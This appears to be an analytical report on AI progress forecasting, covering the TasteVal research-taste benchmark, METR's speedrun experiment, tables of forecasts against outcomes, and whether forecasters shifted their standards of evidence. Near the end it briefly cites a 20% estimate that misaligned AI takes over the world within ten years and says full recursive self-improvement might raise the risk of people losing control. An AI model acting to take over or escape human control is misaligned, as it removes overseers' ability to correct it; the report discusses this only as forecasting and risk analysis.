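*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark measures only the last two. It gives the model one of eight open-ended AI research problems, and the model decides which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the code and reports the results, so a model cannot score well just because it is a good programmer.

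The score depends on how much computing power the model uses for its experiments, so a model that matches an expert's result with half as much is scored as having twice the expert's taste. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human run.

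The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than these experts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The best of two or three recruits is also a lower standard than the best researcher at a leading laboratory.

Measured this way, the best models' research taste has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final results have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends are possible if progress on a problem slows over time. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach 97 points, but gains only two of those points in the last 20 hours. A model that reaches 97 points in 20 hours counts as twice as efficient, yet it may finish only a point ahead. The three-month doubling therefore shows that models are wasting fewer experiments, but not that their discoveries are improving at the same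 rate.

METR's results have been less favorable. In its November update, models did worse on open-ended tasks than on those a program could mark. In an earlier experiment that helps to show where agents stop finding improvements, METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR expressed the result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement.

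People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in training speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The agents could spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were due to chance. The longest expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent does as well as a person given the same money, was $3,300. Both gained about 1.3% at that budget, and an agent that spent three times as much gained very little more.

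The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original, though he praised one clever optimisation by GPT-5.5.

Differences between the two experiments could explain much of the contrast. The speedrun's contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the agents had few easy improvements left to find, whereas TasteVal's problems were new. Opus 5.5 is also a later model than any METR tried in its experiment, and METR's agents had to write their own code.

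Neither experiment tested whether a model can decide which problems are worth studying. OpenAI's staff still think they choose problems better than AI does, and high-level planning makes up a very small part of what their agents write. Until somebody tests this ability, the claim that AI has good research judgement applies only to designing experiments for a problem a person has chosen.

### Data or definitions?

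Even if every company published everything, people could still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define the term differently. OpenAI defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which METR thinks is already happening at Anthropic. The Indian Express uses it to mean an AI that designs and builds its own successor without human involvement, which no company has reported.

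The choice of measure matters just as much when judging forecasts. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI research does not speed up this much until early 2027, so Rodriguez thinks the world may be a few months ahead of it. Naam calculates that the same scenario overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that agents can complete. Rodriguez is comparing the pace of progress, while Naam is comparing how reliably agents work alone. They could both be right if unreliable agents can still help people speed up research a great deal.

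The disagreement between Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% is also mostly about definitions, because the two figures use different success rates. More data could show whether the 80% horizon is really growing slowly. OpenAI could track success on the same kinds of task every month, and Google could release figures for a second period.

To determine how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without agents, or at least see how spending on staff, experiments and agents changed as progress sped up. METR saw some of this evidence, which was not public. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

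## Have the two sides changed their standards of evidence?

Each side accuses the other of deciding what counts as proof after seeing the results. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Dario Amodei complained in September 2025 that people had called his forecast about AI-written code false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers, something he had never predicted. Naam says forecasters who expect superintelligence soon should stop relying on benchmark charts now that OpenAI and Google have published data on real work.

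It can be right to change a standard. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, for example, its engineers had found that many of the hidden tests rejected correct code. Three questions help to tell a fair revision from an evasion:

- **Was the old standard faulty, whatever the result?** A test that rejects correct patches is a bad test whether models score 20% or 80%.
- **Did people state the new standard before the next result came in?** If not, they may have picked one that they knew would suit them.
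- **Would they have raised the same fault if the result had gone the other way?** Nobody can check this directly, but it is a good sign when people apply an objection to evidence that favours their own side.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares dated forecasts and claims with what happened. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Dwarkesh Patel hosts an interview podcast.

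| Date | Who | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | About 50% of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025, by Greenblatt's estimate |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 scenario | A superhuman coder arrives in 2027 | Still open |
| Spring 2025 | Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis | AI won't do most messy tasks of over an hour reasonably well within 12 months | Apparently right |
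| June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | Normal humanlike work is hard to get from language models | Best score on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% |
| August 2025 | David Sacks | Predictions of a rapid take-off "were wrong" | No runaway, but Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed |
| August 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt | Time horizons will double about every 170 days | About every 110 days, as of November 2026 |
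| January 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | A 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei | Models may do most or all of engineers' work in six to 12 months | Due by January 2027 |
| March 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | A horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
| April 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | AI is making AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast | METR's October estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.7 times |
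| November 2026 | Prakash Narayanan | Recursive self-improvement within a year | Due by November 2027 |

### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) nevertheless presented the forecast as a threat to thousands of programming jobs.

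When the six months were up, The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to assess the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, though not uniformly. Greenblatt estimated the share for the whole company at about half of all merged lines. He thought it would be closer to 90% if it included every useful piece of code, even scripts that people run once and throw away.

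Amodei changed his standard after the deadline. He narrowed the claim from "the code" to the code of Anthropic and some partners, and then to many teams, without saying what was wrong with the broader reading. Some critics did no better. In *Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong discussion of the forecast, one commenter marked it false, arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code. Greenblatt also thinks the share of code says little about productivity, and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. He still scored the forecast by merged lines, the measure most people would have assumed.

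The forecast looked better a few months later. In January 2026 Anthropic's Boris Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026), although Anthropic itself reported about 80% that year. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), John Gruber says he had marked the forecast's anniversary on his calendar expecting a laugh, but decided that Amodei had been wrong only in being "too facile". The forecast was some months too early for Anthropic's code and much further off for everyone's code.

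Anthropic made another forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out in advance what would count as success, which should make it harder for anyone to choose the criteria afterwards.

### Forecasters who moved in both directions

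At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029. He had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by that summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He lowered his estimate to 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

By April 2026 Greenblatt had raised his estimate to just under 30%. He explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that several models had beaten his expectations and that he had underestimated agents' horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected these horizons to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. He passes the test because he revised his estimate in both directions in response to kinds of evidence he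 had named beforehand.

Greenblatt's estimate of how much AI speeds up research looks worse. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), also from April, he guessed that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Zvi compares Greenblatt's similar forecast for the whole year with METR's finding at Anthropic, and says anyone who had to change their mind a lot had made a mistake earlier. That criticism is too strong for the April figure, which described conditions six months before METR finished its work in October. AI may have helped much more by then.

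In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would stay under about 40. In March, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she judged this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. She made the change openly and gave her reasons, but her first forecast may prove better. In its November update, METR estimated that the best models could do tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week, which is at the top of her January range and less than half her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

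The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, first moved its dates later and then earlier. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would match top human experts at nearly all mental work by 2028. In August he moved that date to the end of 2029, and by January 2026 he had moved it to December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

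Newspapers reported a bigger retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for instance, contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for AI that codes by itself. The group objects that such articles compared the year it had thought most likely with a new median, the date by which it gives such AI even odds of arriving. A forecast that allows for some very late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so part of the reported delay came from comparing two different measures.

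In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original project, charts the authors' forecasts moving towards its own more cautious view during 2025 and then quickly moving back.

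AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives good reasons for most of the change, such as METR's revised tasks and new results. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody had shown that three years was wrong, so this part fails the test. The cut brings the date forward by about six months, because going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings and he estimates four months per doubling.

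The group's next revision was fairer. In the summer, AI Futures Project (2026) stopped relying mainly on time horizons and gave most weight to how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, while also considering company revenue. It argued that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, which is true whichever way the results go. The change also hardly moved its forecast dates. One weakness of the new measure is that it draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the group admits that an unconscious bias towards its existing views may have affected its choice of estimates.

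It also graded its own scenario and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. It acknowledged that it had been wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and that its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI.

### Claims without a number

Sceptics and accelerationists have been proved wrong less often, partly because few of their claims include a figure and a date. Marcus and Davis did take a checkable position when they ridiculed a social media post predicting that AI would handle most messy tasks of over an hour within 12 months, and they seem to have been right. In March 2026, OpenAI's own agents completed only 23% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks.

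Patel's claim is harder to judge. He wrote that big companies were slow to use language models because it was "genuinely hard" to get normal humanlike labour out of them, not because managers were timid (Dwarkesh, 2025). Agents have since become much better at freelance projects, but he didn't say what level of success would prove him wrong. Sacks likewise never said how fast progress would have to be to count as a take-off.

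Some critics have made concessions. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls most of the benchmarks he has seen "basically garbage" and agrees that METR's tasks suit AI. But he accepts that METR's chart refutes the strongest version of the claim that progress has stalled, which he thinks was reasonable in summer 2025.

### From test scores to maintainers' approval

Once models were passing most of the benchmarks' tests, sceptics emphasised whether a maintainer would accept the code. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the point in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, though the shift can look like raising the standard because models had met the old one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their warning that even highly regarded coding benchmarks leave out much of real software engineering. METR published its first comparison of tests with human review in August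 2025 and a larger one in March 2026, even though both weakened its own best-known chart. This change therefore passes all three parts of the test.

Sceptics would be inconsistent if they trusted human judges only while models did badly. Anyone who cited the first Remote Labor Index scores as evidence that AI can't do real jobs should give the latest scores the same weight.

Safety advocates have been slower to change. In April 2026, a month after METR's larger study, the AI Futures Project still called the time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Greenblatt did try to allow for code quality when he guessed that month that Anthropic's best internal model would beat an engineer familiar with the code on about half of five-hour tasks. OpenAI's data imply a 50% horizon of only about two hours even in October. The companies and definitions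 differ, but the data suggest his guess was too high.

### From coding to research judgement

Sceptics also now put more weight on whether AI can choose good experiments than on whether it can code. Even a perfect score on a coding test wouldn't show whether it can choose them, and many people who expect a take-off had drawn the same distinction. The AI 2027 forecast listed the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher as separate milestones. In August 2025 Greenblatt thought that going from automating research engineering to automating all of AI research might take three to 18 months.

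In April 2026 he also said that good judgement could be recognised by how much an AI got out of expensive experiments. If it got more out of them than top human experts, it would effectively have research taste as good as theirs. He thought this was at least several years away at the current rate. Six months later, Claude Opus 5.5 did better on this measure than the experts recruited for TasteVal. The result doesn't refute him, because those experts were probably not the best in the field, but it does count against his estimate, since he had named the measure beforehand.

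Sceptics can fairly reply that TasteVal did not test whether AI can choose which problem to work on. But Narayanan and Kapoor's team also gave its agents the research questions when it tested them on two unpublished papers. Dismissing TasteVal for this reason while treating the two rejected papers as proof that AI lacks judgement would be inconsistent.

The AI Futures Project treats this evidence unevenly too. One of its forecasters says in the summer update that the group doesn't track research taste as a sign of when automated coding will arrive. The same forecaster counts early results showing Claude Opus 5 level with human experts as a reason to expect automated coding sooner, but doesn't say what result would have been a reason to expect it later.

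### From coding milestones to self-improvement

In April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement a main category of risk, and AI 2027 explained that a superhuman coder would matter because it would probably speed up AI progress substantially. These dates don't support an objection accelerationists could raise, that safety advocates used to treat coding ability as the warning sign and began to stress self-improvement when agents learned to code and no catastrophe followed.

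Anthropic's change is more questionable. Its old threshold was AI that could automate entry-level research work. As its models neared that threshold, Anthropic complained that deciding whether they had reached it had become too subjective. Its newer threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Subjectivity is a fault in a standard, but Anthropic might not have complained about it if its models had been far below the threshold.

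Anthropic also made a prediction that proved much too reassuring, unless its staff's estimates of their own productivity mean very little. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, staff estimated in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Anthropic said that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a gain of about 40-fold, while Greenblatt thought about fivefold would be enough. By October the staff's average estimate had risen to 12-fold, and METR judged that progress had already doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

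METR applied the same objection to surveys that pointed in opposite directions. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how badly people answer such questions. It took the same view of the October polls, which made AI's effect look enormous. In May, six months before it reported that AI was speeding up research, METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked how large such a speedup could be before AI fully automated the work.

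Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, did something similar. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he considers the growth in the staff's estimates rapid but doubts their size, because developers in the slowdown trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Safety advocates often explain why that trial provides little evidence about danger, but Todd used it to question a number that would have helped their case.

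### What would change their minds?

A few people and organisations have said what result would change their views or show that something important had happened.

| Who | Condition | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast | Probably not; about twice as fast at Anthropic |
| Ryan Greenblatt, April 2026 | AI is as useful to Anthropic as staff working four times as fast | Possibly |
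| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Nobody at the AI companies expects an automated coder by 2029 | No |
| Arvind Narayanan, 2026 | A discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement | Depends on the definition |
| Gary Marcus, Nathan Witkin, David Sacks, Prakash Narayanan, Dwarkesh Patel, Ramez Naam | None that they appear to have stated | – |

METR (2025) wrote that a threefold increase might indicate that AI was having "truly transformative effects" on research productivity, and that it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true figure were already that high.

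Greenblatt's condition is the most precise. If he came to believe that AI was worth a fourfold speedup of Anthropic's staff, his median date for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. Nobody has measured this directly, but his own formula gives a rough answer:

$$G = \frac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \frac{1}{3}$$

Here $L$ is how many times faster the staff work, and $G$ is how many times faster AI progresses. He assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from more computing power for training. The exponent is below one because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If $L$ is 4, $G$ is about 1.76.

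METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old speed and would have reached 1.2 times that old speed without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.67 times as fast, which requires $L$ to be about 3.5 under the formula. This is close to Greenblatt's fourfold condition, but METR's plausible range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, which gives an $L$ between 1.7 and 6.

Even if the condition is met, it is more about timing than about risk. Greenblatt has estimated about a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years, but he didn't say how much a fourfold speedup would change that estimate. The AI Futures Project's condition is also about timing, and it is the only one in the table that would make a safety advocate expect automated coding later.

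On the other side, Narayanan now allows that recursive self-improvement could be an exception to the normal-technology framework. O'Reilly quotes an earlier passage in which he denied this. But Narayanan gives no measurement that would settle whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It probably has by OpenAI's loose definition, but not by the stricter one, in which AI builds its successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the stricter kind, full recursive self-improvement, might increase the risk of people losing control.

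The framework is also hard to refute because it describes how technology affects society in general and doesn't depend on any particular prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological for this reason.

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel at least explains what he thinks will prevent a runaway: limits on computing power and on data from human experts. METR tentatively concluded that neither would hold Anthropic back within a year. New data could prove Naam's estimate of the feedback wrong, but he hasn't named a result that would make him more worried. No result could change Prakash Narayanan's estimate of "literally zero", because under the ordinary rules of probability no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

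Greenblatt thinks better measurements of how much AI speeds up work inside the companies could change views on every side. He would expect automated AI research sooner if the speedup were much larger than he thought, and he expects some people at Anthropic would predict later dates if it were smaller. He believes many sceptics would also change their views somewhat.
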